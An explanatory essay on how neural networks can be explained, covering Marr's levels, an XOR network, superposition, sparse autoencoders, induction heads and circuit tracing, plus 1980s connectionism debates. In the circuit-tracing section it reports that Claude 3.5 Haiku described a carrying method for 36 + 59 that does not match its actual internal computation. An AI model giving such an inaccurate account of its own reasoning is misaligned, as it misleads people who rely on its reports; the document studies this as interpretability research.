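# Levels of abstraction and emergence in explanations of neural network behaviour

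## What are the different levels at which a neural network can be explained?

An artificial neural network is a computer program made of many small calculating units and the numerical connections between them. These networks recognise images, translate text and drive chatbots such as ChatGPT. Anyone with access to a network's files can read every number in it, but doing so rarely explains why the network gives one answer and not another, since a large network holds billions of numbers and nobody chose them by hand. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* that computer scientists have created systems they do not understand.

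Researchers therefore also describe networks in coarser terms. They may describe a group of units that work together, the procedure the network follows, or the task its developers trained it to do. Researchers usually call these descriptions "levels", but the word covers two different ideas, which even specialists have confused.

### The parts of a network

A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, which is the strength of that connection, adds the results together with a constant called the bias, and passes the sum through a simple function. The output is the unit's activation. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, work through a unit with weights 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and a bias of 0.5. For the inputs 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1, the sum is 0.87. The simplest function, and perhaps the most common, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged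 and turns negative numbers into 0. With a ReLU, this unit's output would be 0.87. If the bias were −1, the sum would be −0.63 and the output 0.

Most networks stack their units in layers. In a feedforward network, the simplest kind, each layer passes its activations to the next and nothing flows back. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

The weights come from training. A training program runs the network on examples, measures how far its outputs are from the desired ones, and sends an error signal backwards through the layers to work out how each weight contributed to the error. It then shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats the process many times. Developers choose the examples and the error measure, but not the weights.

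A language model is a network that processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. It is trained mainly to predict the next token. Whitney (2026), in *NN Review*, a set of lecture slides, gives the opening "It was a dark and stormy" and lists scored continuations, including "night" at 0.894 and "evening" at 0.045. Good predictions often depend on words some distance away. In Whitney's other example, a chicken didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired or too wide, where "it" refers to the chicken in the first case and the road in the second. Modern language models handle such links with attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. For each token, a head calculates how much to draw on each of the other available tokens and mixes in their information in those proportions. A layer usually has many heads working in parallel.

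### Parts and wholes

One sense of "level" is level of composition, where units make up circuits and circuits make up the whole network. A circuit is a set of connected parts that together carry out an identifiable computation, and it may include attention heads as well as units.

Not every group of connected units counts as a circuit. In *Levels*, the philosopher Carl Craver (2015) argues that a part, in the scientific sense, has to contribute to some activity of the whole. A dog could be divided into a front quarter, a hindquarter and two midsections of equal length, but these slices don't correspond to anything the dog does. An investigator must therefore specify an activity before identifying the parts. The same is true of circuits, because a unit that matters for one behaviour of a network may be irrelevant to another.

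Neuroscientists often call a property "emergent" if it appears only when the parts of a system work together. Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988), in *Computational Neuroscience*, describe nerve circuits that produce a rhythm although no isolated cell in them sets the pace.

### Marr's three questions

The other sense of "level" comes from David Marr, who studied vision in brains and machines. Marr (1982) argued that fully understanding an information-processing device requires answering three kinds of question about it, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

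The computational level concerns what a device computes and why. Marr's example is a cash register, which adds rather than multiplies because addition matches what shoppers expect of a bill. Buying nothing should cost nothing, the order of the goods should not matter, paying for two piles separately should cost the same as paying for them together, and returning an item should cancel its price. These conditions define addition.

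An explanation at the algorithmic level describes how the device represents numbers and what steps it takes to get from input to output. A register might use decimal digits, adding the rightmost column first and carrying when a column's sum exceeds 9. It could also use binary digits, with different steps.

The implementation level concerns the physical parts that carry out those steps, such as notched wheels or transistors. A child adding on paper may follow the same algorithm as the register using entirely different physical parts. For a brain, this level covers the neurons and how they excite or inhibit one another (Bechtel and Shagrir, 2015).

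Marr described the three levels as only loosely coupled. Many algorithms can perform the same computation, and many machines can run the same algorithm. Knowing how a machine works is also not enough to determine what it computes. In an example from Sejnowski and colleagues, someone could describe exactly how the slider on a slide rule moves and which marks line up, and still miss that the device multiplies. It multiplies because the marks stand for logarithms, and adding two logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers.

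### Why the two senses are different

The carrying algorithm is not a part of addition in the way that a wheel is a part of a cash register because, as Craver notes, it has no location inside the computation. In the section *Size levels* of the same paper, Craver treats Marr's levels as different ways of describing the same system. Moving from algorithm to computation therefore need not mean moving to something bigger.

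In *Marr's Three Levels*, the philosopher Ron McClamrock (1991) had already traced the confusion to Marr's own scheme. McClamrock argues that the step down from computation to algorithm combines two changes. One breaks an activity into smaller pieces, and the other switches from describing the pieces by their role in the whole to describing them by their local form. One change can happen without the other. For example, machine language, the raw numbers that a processor reads, translates almost one for one into assembly language, which labels each number with the job it does at that point in the program. The labels add each piece's function without changing its size.

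McClamrock's solution is to distinguish a system's levels of organisation from Marr's three questions. A system may have one level or a dozen, which investigation has to establish, and all three questions can be asked at each. This distinction bears on a 1985 dispute between Donald Broadbent and the psychologists James McClelland and David Rumelhart, who built network models of the mind, over whose theory belonged at the algorithmic level. Broadbent held that traditional psychological models did, which reduced the networks to mere implementation. McClelland and Rumelhart argued that their networks belonged there, which would have made the two kinds of model direct rivals. On McClamrock's view, there is no single algorithmic level, because one algorithm can carry out the steps of another.

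Claims at all three of Marr's levels can be about the same circuit, at the same level of composition. Suppose a group of attention heads and units in a language model makes verbs agree with their subjects, so that the model writes "the keys are" and not "the keys is". He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) use this kind of grammatical ability to illustrate Marr's levels. A computational claim is that the model completes sentences grammatically. An algorithmic claim is that it finds the subject, determines whether the subject is singular or plural, and then picks the matching verb form. An implementation claim would identify the units that encode the subject's number.

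Marr's implementation level should describe the physical system, which for an artificial network is a computer chip, but researchers such as Ku and colleagues use it to describe weights and units, which are software. This does little harm, since McClamrock had already pointed out that the basic steps of one program may run on another program, with the hardware at a lower level.

### A network with two hidden units

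These descriptions are easier to compare in a very small network. Its task is to compute "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs, x and y, is 1, and 0 otherwise. A hallway light with a switch at each end works the same way, since flipping either switch changes the light.

XOR has a place in the history of the field because, as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969, a single simple unit cannot compute it. If the four possible inputs are the corners of a square, such a unit can only draw one straight line through the square and answer 1 on one side and 0 on the other. The two corners where the answer should be 1 lie diagonally opposite each other, and no straight line separates them from the other two. Two hidden units solve the problem. Jurafsky and Martin present this solution, which they take from an earlier textbook by Ian Goodfellow and colleagues:

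h1 = ReLU(x + y)

h2 = ReLU(x + y − 1)

output = h1 − 2·h2

(Their version also applies a ReLU to the output, which changes nothing for these four inputs.)

| x | y | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output = h1 − 2·h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Nine numbers fully describe the network at the level of weights: six weights and three biases, two of which are 0. These numbers determine everything in the table.

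The unit h2 is easy to interpret because it computes the logical function AND. Its output is 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. The textbook chapter *Feedforward Neural Networks* uses the same formula for AND inside another small network. We can answer all three of Marr's questions even for this single unit. It computes AND by adding the inputs, subtracting 1 and replacing any negative result with 0. Two weights of 1 and a bias of −1 implement those steps.

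The unit h1 is harder to interpret. Its values down the table are 0, 1, 1, 2. The logical function OR, which is true when at least one input is 1, would give 0, 1, 1, 1. The difference is 0, 0, 0, 1, which is AND, so h1 equals OR plus AND, which makes it a mixed unit in these terms. No single hidden unit equals OR, but OR is still present in the hidden layer, because h1 − h2 gives 0, 1, 1, 1. Researchers use the word "feature" for a property of the input that a network represents internally, and networks often represent a feature as a particular combination, or direction, across several units.

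Jurafsky and Martin point out that the two hidden units together give the input pairs (0, 1) and (1, 0) the same hidden state, with h1 at 1 and h2 at 0. The hidden layer has merged the two cases that need the same answer, and a straight line can now separate them from the others. The merging also discards information, so no later layer could recover which of the two inputs was the 1.

One way to describe the network's algorithm is "OR minus AND". The output h1 − 2·h2 equals (h1 − h2) − h2, where h1 − h2 is OR and h2 is AND. The network computes whether at least one input is on, then subtracts the case where both are.

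Another answer is that the network counts the ones and tests whether there is exactly one. Then h1 is the number of ones, and h2 is the amount by which that number exceeds one. Subtracting twice the excess from the count turns 0, 1 and 2 into 0, 1 and 0. Described this way, h1 no longer looks mixed, because it stands for a single quantity, so whether a unit is mixed can depend on the terms used to describe it.

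Both algorithms fit every row of the table, including the hidden values, so the table alone cannot show that one is the network's real algorithm and the other only a convenient summary. Testing such a claim requires intervening on the network's internal state.

### What each description is good for

The task description takes the least work to use. Someone who knows only that the network computes XOR can predict all four outputs, and can do the same for any other network that performs the task correctly. One such network adds ReLU(x − y) to ReLU(y − x) to check whether the inputs differ. But the task description isn't enough to predict the effects of damage. Removing h2 from the original network changes only the output for (1, 1), which becomes 2. Removing either hidden unit from the alternative makes the output wrong for (0, 1) or (1, 0), depending on the unit, and leaves (1, 1) correct.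 Marr observed more generally that algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they are under strain or deprived of information.

An algorithmic description is more useful to someone who wants to change the network. Suppose they want to turn XOR into OR. Since the algorithm is "OR minus AND", the obvious edit is to delete h2, the AND unit, but the output is then h1, which is 0, 1, 1, 2 instead of OR. The formula is correct, but it does not show where in the network its terms are. Because h1 already contains one copy of AND, the network has to subtract AND once to get OR and a second time to get XOR, which is why the last weight is −2. Changing that weight to −1 gives OR exactly. An editor needs the algorithm to know what to remove, and the description of the units to know where and how much.

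The weights cover cases that the other descriptions leave out. If x and y are both 0.5, "exactly one input is 1" is false, and the truth tables for OR and AND have no row for these inputs. The arithmetic still gives an output of 1, because h1 is 1 and h2 is 0. If x is 2 and y is 0, the output is 0. Anyone can check such cases by hand when the network has nine numbers. With billions, a computer can still calculate the output for any given input, but a person reading the numbers will not see what the network will do.

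## How much do single units and circuits explain?

In the XOR network, one hidden unit, h2, computed AND, while the other gave a mixture of AND and OR. A network made entirely of units like h2 would be fairly easy to explain, because an investigator could find out what each unit responds to and then follow the connections. Neuroscientists tried this approach on brains long before anyone tried it on large artificial networks.

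### Units with one job

*Single Units and Sensation* (1972), by the physiologist Horace Barlow, set out five "dogmas" that became known as the neuron doctrine. The first was that understanding a nervous system requires studying cells and their interactions, and nothing larger or smaller, because behaviour depends on how those interactions are organised. Another was that the senses represent a stimulus as completely as possible with as few active neurons as possible. If only a few neurons are active, each has to represent something fairly specific, so finding out what makes a neuron fire is a large part of explaining what it does.

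In 1959 Jerome Lettvin and colleagues reported that the frog's retina has five classes of output cell, each responding to a different pattern in space and time. Barlow (1969), in *Pattern Recognition and the Responses of Sensory Neurons*, described this as "feature extraction", a first step towards recognising what is in an image. Barlow and another physiologist, Keffer Hartline, had studied the same cells, and at first neither believed much of the report.

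Selective units also turned up in artificial networks. In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied InceptionV1, a network that classifies photographs, and found families of units that detect curves. Each unit responds to a curve of a certain size at one angle, and the family covers all the angles. Later layers contain more complex detectors, including a unit for dog heads seen from any direction. Some units detect things that nobody had thought to look for. One family responds when an image has fine detail on one side and blur on the other, which helps find the edge of an object against an out-of-focus background.

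The evidence for the curve detectors is unusually thorough. Images generated to activate one of these units as strongly as possible contained curves. Photographs that activated it strongly also contained curves at the expected angle, and as the researchers rotated such a photograph, the unit gradually stopped responding while its neighbour in the family became active. The weights show how the units detect curves. Each curve detector receives strong positive connections from simpler curve detectors in an earlier layer, and these connections are arranged along the shape of the curve. Units that detect circles and spirals take input from the curve detectors. Finally, the researchers set all the weights of a curve-detecting circuit by hand, following their own account of how it works, and the handmade version behaved much like the original. The account is incomplete, since the trained circuit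 also has many small weights whose role they could not explain.

### Why units are a poor place to stop

InceptionV1 also contains a unit that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Units like this, which respond to several unrelated features, are called polysemantic. Olah and colleagues checked whether cats and cars share some subtle visual property, but the images generated to activate the unit contained whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element.

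Units with several meanings also make the connections between them hard to interpret. If a unit with five meanings feeds another unit with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible relationships, which an investigator cannot examine separately.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) investigated one explanation for polysemantic units. A layer of n units produces n numbers, which define a point in n-dimensional space. That space can hold only n mutually perpendicular directions, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions it can hold grows exponentially with n. A network that represents features as nearly perpendicular directions can therefore store many more features than it has units, an arrangement called superposition.

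If feature i has direction Wᵢ and is present with strength xᵢ, the state of the layer is the sum

x₁W₁ + x₂W₂ + x₃W₃ + …

A later unit reads a feature by measuring how far the network's state points in that feature's direction. Other features do not affect the reading if the directions are exactly perpendicular, but if they are only nearly perpendicular, each active feature adds a small false signal to the readings for the others. Elhage and colleagues call this interference.

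"Toy Models of Superposition" demonstrated the effect by training very small networks to compress five features into two numbers and then recover them with a ReLU. When the features were always present, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, in directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

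Superposition works only if the features that share a space rarely occur together. Suppose five features, called A to E in order, have directions of length 1, with 72 degrees between neighbours. If only A is present, with strength 1, the readings are 1 for A, 0.31 for its neighbours B and E, and −0.81 for C and D. Subtracting 0.31 from each reading and applying a ReLU leaves 0.69 for A and 0 for the rest, so the network recovers the right feature, somewhat weakened. If A and C are both present with strength 1, the readings are 0.19 for each of them and 0.62 for B, which lies between them. After the same subtraction and ReLU, the only feature left is B, which was not present.

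When a layer stores more features than it has units, some units have to respond to several features. These experiments show that networks can learn superposition under simple conditions, although Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far their findings carry over to larger networks. A unit that responds to several features does not prove superposition. The XOR network stored two features in two units, so each feature could have had its own unit, but h1 still responded to both.

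### Testing the methods on a chip

Even if every unit had a single job, studying units one at a time could still mislead. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard neuroscience methods to a chip that engineers already understand completely. The chip was the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and Commodore 64 and is almost identical to the processor in the Atari games console. Another team had photographed the silicon under a microscope and worked out how all 3,510 transistors were connected, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the chip and record or alter anything in it. They used three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, as the chip's "behaviours".

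Neuroscientists often study what an animal can no longer do after damage to part of its brain. Jonas and Kording did the equivalent for every transistor, forcing each in turn to stay on and checking whether each game still drew its first picture.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games still start | 1,565 |
| One game fails | 186 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
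| All three games fail | 1,560 |

(The published counts add up to 3,511, one more than the chip has.)

The 186 transistors that stopped only one game belong to parts such as adders, which carry out simple operations for any program that needs them. A transistor can be essential to one game and not another because the games use different operations while starting up. Testing a fourth game would probably change which transistors seem specific to one game. An investigator who saw the same pattern in a brain might report having found the *Donkey Kong* cells, a conclusion Jonas and Kording call "grossly misleading".

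They also looked for "tuning", the relationship between a cell's activity and some property of the outside world. Counting each switch from off to on as a nerve impulse, they compared each transistor's activity with the brightness of the pixel that the console had just drawn. A few transistors showed a strong relationship, but the wiring diagram shows that none of the five examples they present is directly involved in setting a pixel's brightness. The two probably matched because both brightness and transistor activity changed from one stage of the game to the next.

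Methods that measure activity over larger areas did only a little better. Average activity in different regions of the chip had rhythms much like those of a brain, but these were by-products of the computation. The researchers also tested whether past activity in one region helped to predict later activity in another. The test correctly showed that the registers, which hold numbers temporarily, influence the accumulator, which holds results. During *Pitfall*, however, it failed to detect the accumulator's influence on the registers. When the researchers reduced the activity of all the transistors to six summary signals, some of these matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches it between reading and writing memory, but finding those two signals does little to explain how the processor works.

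Jonas and Kording thought that disabling transistors would be far more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, or if the researcher already knew that processors contain adders and could look for one.

One reply is that trained networks are too different from designed chips for the result to carry over. Jonas and Kording themselves advised caution about extending it to brains, because brains evolved, whereas a small team designed the chip in a few years. Language models also learn their own strategies during training, as Anthropic explains in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The console also loads each game as a program and runs it on the same transistors, so none of them could be specialised for *Donkey Kong*. But a trained network holds what it has learned in its weights, and training can produce units devoted to one kind of content, such as dog heads.

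This reply makes a claim such as "this unit is for dogs" more plausible than its counterpart for the chip, but it does not make the methods more reliable. Trained networks also reuse general-purpose parts, and nobody has a labelled wiring diagram to check the answer against. A better defence of the curve detectors is that Olah and colleagues did more than measure what the units respond to. They also traced what feeds into the units and what uses their output, then built a working copy.

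### From units to features

If networks store features as directions across many units, researchers have to find those directions before they can trace the connections between them. A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It takes the activations of a layer, x, converts them into a much longer list of feature strengths, f, and tries to rebuild the original activations from that list:

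f = ReLU(Ax + a)

x̂ = Bf + b

Here A and B are tables of weights, a and b are lists of constants, and x̂ is the rebuilt copy. Each column of B is the direction of one feature. Training reduces the quantity

|x − x̂|² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + f₃ + …)

The term on the left is the error in the copy. The other term penalizes the use of features, which pushes the autoencoder to describe each input with only a few. Researchers then label each feature by looking at the texts or images that activate it most strongly.

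The experimenter chooses in advance how many features the list can hold and the value of λ, which sets the strength of the penalty. Both choices affect the result. With a longer list, a broad feature often breaks up into several narrower ones, an effect researchers call feature splitting.

To see how this happens, suppose a layer has two units, whose activations are (1, 0.3) for text about Texas law and (1, −0.3) for text about Texas sport. We set λ to 0.1, give every direction a length of 1 and leave out the constants.

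- With room for one feature, the autoencoder can learn a general "Texas" direction, (1, 0). The squared error is 0.09 and the penalty is 0.1, a total of 0.19.
- With room for two, it can learn separate "Texas law" and "Texas sport" features. The error disappears, and the penalty is about 0.10.
- With room for three, it could learn "Texas", "law" and "sport" and use two of them at a time. The error is again 0, but the strengths are 1 and 0.3, so the penalty is 0.13.

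A person would probably find the last description most natural, but the two narrow features have the lowest total. The autoencoder therefore has no feature for Texas in general, even though the layer treats the two kinds of text almost alike.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a feature for law and government in Texas. It was active when the model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, even though the legal part of its meaning had little to do with the task. They also note that, because of feature splitting, two features that look distinct may belong to the same mechanism.

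A network's features therefore can't be counted until someone specifies the settings, and researchers have no agreed definition of a feature that would determine those settings. Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions and preferred to define a feature as any property of the input to which a large enough network would reliably devote a unit. They conceded that this definition is slightly circular. It also makes the list of features depend on the size of an imagined network. This leaves open whether one of the possible lists is the correct one.

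### The induction circuit

The best-studied circuit in language models continues a pattern that has already appeared in the text. For example, if the text so far is "Ada Lovelace wrote to Babbage. Ada" and each word is one token, the circuit makes "Lovelace" more likely as the next token. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) describe the circuit as a pair of attention heads in different layers in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*.

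1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head looks one position back from every token and stores what it finds there. The position of "Lovelace" now holds a record that the token before it was "Ada".
2. In a later layer, the model is processing the second "Ada". A head called the induction head looks for positions whose record matches the current token, and finds "Lovelace".
3. The induction head copies the identity of the token at that position towards the output, which raises the score of "Lovelace" as the next token.

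The circuit follows the rule that if A was followed by B earlier in the text, B is likely to follow A again. This explanation is at Marr's algorithmic level, and it also identifies the parts that carry out each step. The circuit works even on repeated sequences of random tokens, so it does not depend on the phrase having appeared in training.

The explanation also predicts that a one-layer network cannot learn this circuit, because the search in step 2 needs the record from step 1. Olsson and colleagues confirmed that one-layer models lacked the large improvement in in-context learning that deeper models show early in training. They then changed the architecture so that a head could match against a blend of each token and the one before it, which makes the previous-token head unnecessary. With this change, one-layer models showed the improvement too.

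It is harder to establish how much of a model's behaviour the circuit explains. The main candidate is in-context learning, in which a model uses earlier text to improve its predictions without any change to its weights. Olsson and colleagues measured this by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. When they removed induction heads from small models that had attention heads but no ordinary units, almost all of the in-context learning disappeared. They had no such experiments for their largest models, where the evidence was mainly correlational. In a model with 13 billion parameters (weights and biases), they found induction heads that also did more abstract work. One matched words across English, French and German. Another, given lines such as "June grape: 1" and "blue pear: 3", where the number stood for a combination of categories, directed about 65% of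 its attention to earlier examples of the right combination.

Removing heads from a larger model at first supported the idea. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) gave Llama-3-8B ten labelled examples and asked it to decide whether a new string of letters repeated a pair, as in "Q A Q A". The intact model was right 91.3% of the time. Removing the 1% of heads that scored highest for induction lowered its accuracy to 59.7%, where guessing would give 50%. Removing the same number of random heads from the same layers lowered it only to 85.9%. When the researchers kept the heads and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones, accuracy fell to 65.3%. This links most of the loss to the matching step rather than to some other job the heads do.

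Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, then showed that induction plays a smaller role than earlier evidence had suggested. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output compactly encodes the task that the prompt's examples illustrate. To find function-vector heads, they recorded each head's average output on prompts with correct examples, inserted that average into prompts with shuffled answers, and measured how much it raised the probability of the right answer.

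Across 12 models, few heads ranked among both the top induction heads and the top function-vector heads, but heads that scored highly as one type tended to score fairly highly as the other. Earlier experiments that removed induction heads had therefore also removed some function-vector heads. When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but spared the top function-vector heads, accuracy on tasks taught by ten examples fell only about as much as when they removed random heads, at least in models with more than a billion parameters. Removing function-vector heads while sparing the top induction heads still reduced accuracy substantially.

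Part of the disagreement arose because researchers had used "in-context learning" to mean two different things. Induction heads matter more for the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens, while function-vector heads matter more for learning a task from examples. The choice of task may matter too. Spotting a repeated pair of letters is close to what induction heads do, while many of Yin and Steinhardt's tasks involve ordinary language. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025) gives an example that no copying circuit can solve. After "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt", the right answer is "Cairo", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

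Induction heads may also depend on more than a previous-token head. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on sequences whose ordering rules depend on a hidden context. Induction heads performed worse on these sequences after the researchers removed other heads that help identify the context. Removing the same number of random heads harmed the model's predictions much less.

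*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) examined eight small open models and found heads with strong induction behaviour in all of them. Removing the single strongest head clearly reduced copying from context in three of the models, but the effect was weak or not statistically significant in the GPT-2 family. The head may still contribute to copying where the effect was weak, since Olsson and colleagues had already warned that heads with similar functions can mask one another's importance. Removing the ordinary units in the same layer did at least as much damage as removing the head. In the smallest model, Pythia-70M, the copying score fell by 2.16 without those units and by 1.41 without the head. The two-head induction circuit is real and researchers can describe each of its steps, but even simple copying also depends on other parts of the network.

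### Tracing the path to one answer

Researchers found the induction circuit by studying heads that behave in a recognisable way. Another approach is to start with a single answer and trace back everything that contributed to it. *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, introduced a method for doing this. Lindsey and colleagues applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024.

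The researchers first build a replacement model, which swaps the original model's units for features trained to closely match the units' combined output. The version for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, in which each node is an active feature and each arrow shows how strongly one feature influences another. Extra nodes represent the replacement model's errors. They then delete the weaker nodes and arrows, and group features with similar meanings by hand.

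Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers test its predictions by altering features in the original model. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph contained a path from Dallas through Texas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated those for California, the answer changed to "Sacramento".

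For the sum 36 + 59, the graph had two main pathways. One estimated the size of the answer by combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get a total near 92. The other worked out the last digit exactly, using a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table, where a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. The model answered 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

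The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply described the school method of adding 6 and 9 to make 15, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, which does not match the graph. The researchers also checked the graph for the answer "95" in this conversation and found the same features active. In Marr's terms, the model's account gives the right computation but the wrong algorithm. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations in its training text, and that it learned to add separately.

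The addition-table feature is also active in text that does not look like arithmetic, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal was founded in 1960, so the publication year of volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995, and the model again has to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9. When the researchers replaced this feature with the one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. Like an adder on the 6502, the feature is used in different tasks, and someone who had tested it only on citations could easily have labelled it a citation feature.

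These examples are successes, and Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successful cases, they say, the mechanisms they describe are only a small fraction of what the model is doing. Some of the gaps arise because the method takes the attention patterns from the original model and treats them as fixed. It can trace the information that a head moved, but it can't explain why the head attended where it did. In one of their own examples, which asks for the opposite of "small", an important step works by changing where heads attend, so the graph misses it. For the same reason, the method would miss the central step of the induction circuit, which is the search for a matching token.

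The other obstacle is size. Lindsey and colleagues report that their most consistent finding was how complex the model's processing is, even for simple prompts. They concluded that only an "overwhelmingly large causal graph" could describe it faithfully. They made their published diagrams readable by removing most of the nodes and merging many of the rest. A graph that kept everything would be more accurate, but it would be about as hard to understand the model from that graph as from the original list of weights.

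## Can behaviour be explained from the task without the network's internals?

One way to avoid the complexity of a large network is to ignore its internals and explain its behaviour from the task it performs. Psychologists and philosophers argued over this approach in the 1980s, when most networks were small models of human memory and language. They disagreed about whether a theory of the mind should include facts about units and connections. Researchers who study language models have since returned to many of their arguments.

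### Theories of the mind or of its hardware

McClelland and Rumelhart proposed that human memory is distributed, meaning that each memory is a pattern of activity across many units and each unit takes part in many memories. In older theories, each word had its own detector, which the psychologist John Morton called a logogen.

Both kinds of theory had to explain why meeting a word makes it easier to recognise the next time, but less so if its form changes, for example from speech to print. Defenders of logogens could explain this by giving each word several detectors, one for each form. A distributed memory needs no extra detectors, because any change that alters the pattern of activity should also alter the benefit.

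Donald Broadbent accepted that the brain probably stores memories in a distributed way, but argued that psychological evidence had no bearing on the matter. Rumelhart and McClelland (1985), in *Levels Indeed! A Response to Broadbent*, report that Broadbent recognised only two levels, the computational and the implementational. Psychological theories belonged at the computational level and distributed storage at the level of implementation, so they could not be rivals. (McClamrock's later account differs, since it has Broadbent placing traditional models at the algorithmic level.)

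Broadbent argued, in part, that distributed and traditional models can compute the same things. Rumelhart and McClelland replied that this equivalence is too weak, and gave the example of sorting. Two programs can produce the same sorted list by different steps. To sort 1,000 names, a program that compares every pair makes 499,500 comparisons, while one that merges short sorted lists into longer ones needs fewer than 10,000. An observer could tell the programs apart by timing them, but not by looking at the finished lists. Psychologists measure such differences, including how long a task takes and which problems people find hard. Rumelhart and McClelland therefore placed their model at the algorithmic level, in direct competition with Morton's.

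Some of Rumelhart and McClelland's colleagues objected that the logogen theory might be like a program in Pascal, a language designed for human programmers, and the network like the assembly code a compiler produces from it. In that case, writing out the assembly code would be wasted effort. Rumelhart and McClelland answered that the two versions match exactly only because a compiler made one from the other. Most programs that someone could write directly in assembly code are not ones a Pascal compiler would produce. Nobody compiled the brain from a psychological theory, so it may have no higher-level description that matches it exactly.

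They preferred a comparison with physics. Newton's mechanics and quantum theory give nearly the same results for most everyday objects, and Newton's is much easier to use. It fails in some situations, but physicists can use quantum theory to work out when. On this view, a logogen is a convenient approximation to a pattern of activity. There may be no exact answer to whether a word has one logogen or three, because a pattern can act as half a logogen.

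### Fodor and Pylyshyn's dilemma

In *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988), Fodor and Pylyshyn raised a different objection to connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind with networks. They argued that it is false as a theory of cognition. They did not accuse its supporters of working at the wrong level, because connectionists say what the nodes in their networks represent, and Fodor and Pylyshyn considered any theory about representations to be a theory of cognition.

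They contrasted it with what they called Classical theories, in which complex representations literally contain simpler ones and mental processes respond to how the parts fit together. For example, a machine might write expressions on a tape, and write "P" whenever it finds an expression of the form "P and Q". Because "A and B" contains "A", a single rule covers the inference from "A and B" to "A" and every other inference of the same form. A simple network could draw the same conclusion by having a node for "A and B" excite a node for "A". But the node for "A and B" does not contain the node for "A". Only its label has parts, and changing the label would not change how the network runs.

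Fodor and Pylyshyn thought this difference mattered because of a property they called systematicity. English speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". Someone who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence and not the other, since each entry is learned separately.

1. Thought is systematic too. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John.
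2. The only available explanation is that the two thoughts consist of the same parts in different arrangements.
3. Representations in connectionist networks have no such parts.
4. The mind is therefore not a connectionist network at the level of thought.

A connectionist can avoid this argument by designing a network that has structured representations and processes that respond to the structure. Fodor and Pylyshyn had no objection to such networks, but said they would only show how a brain might run a Classical theory. Connectionism would then be either wrong about thought or neutral about it, and if neutral, it might constrain psychology no more than biochemistry does. Another option they mention is to keep structured representations but link them by mere association, which they thought could not explain why one thought follows sensibly from another. A third is to restrict networks to a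 modest role in drawing statistical inferences.

Step 3 can hold for distributed representations even though a pattern across many units has parts, because the parts have to be of the right kind. Suppose a network represents features as directions and adds them together. Adding the directions for "John", "loves" and "the girl" gives the same total for "John loves the girl" and "the girl loves John", so the total doesn't show who loves whom. Separate directions for "John as lover" and "John as loved" would distinguish the two sentences. But as Fodor and Pylyshyn point out about a similar proposal, these two features would be no more related to each other than either is to "has a handle". The design therefore doesn't explain why a network that has one should also have the other.

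### Approximate rules

Smolensky (1988), in *On the proper treatment of connectionism*, described a possibility that the dilemma leaves out. A network merely implements a symbolic theory if the theory completely and exactly describes what the network does at the level of concepts. Smolensky hypothesised that no such description exists for intuitive thinking. In his view, the exact laws apply to units, each of which represents something finer than a concept. Rules stated in terms of concepts are only approximate or incomplete, much as the rule for the XOR network covers only inputs of 0 and 1.

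The accuracy of the approximation depends on the kind of thinking. Smolensky expected a symbolic program to closely describe a physics beginner who consciously works through a list of instructions. He expected symbolic descriptions to be rough for an expert, who has practised enough to see the answer without going through the steps.

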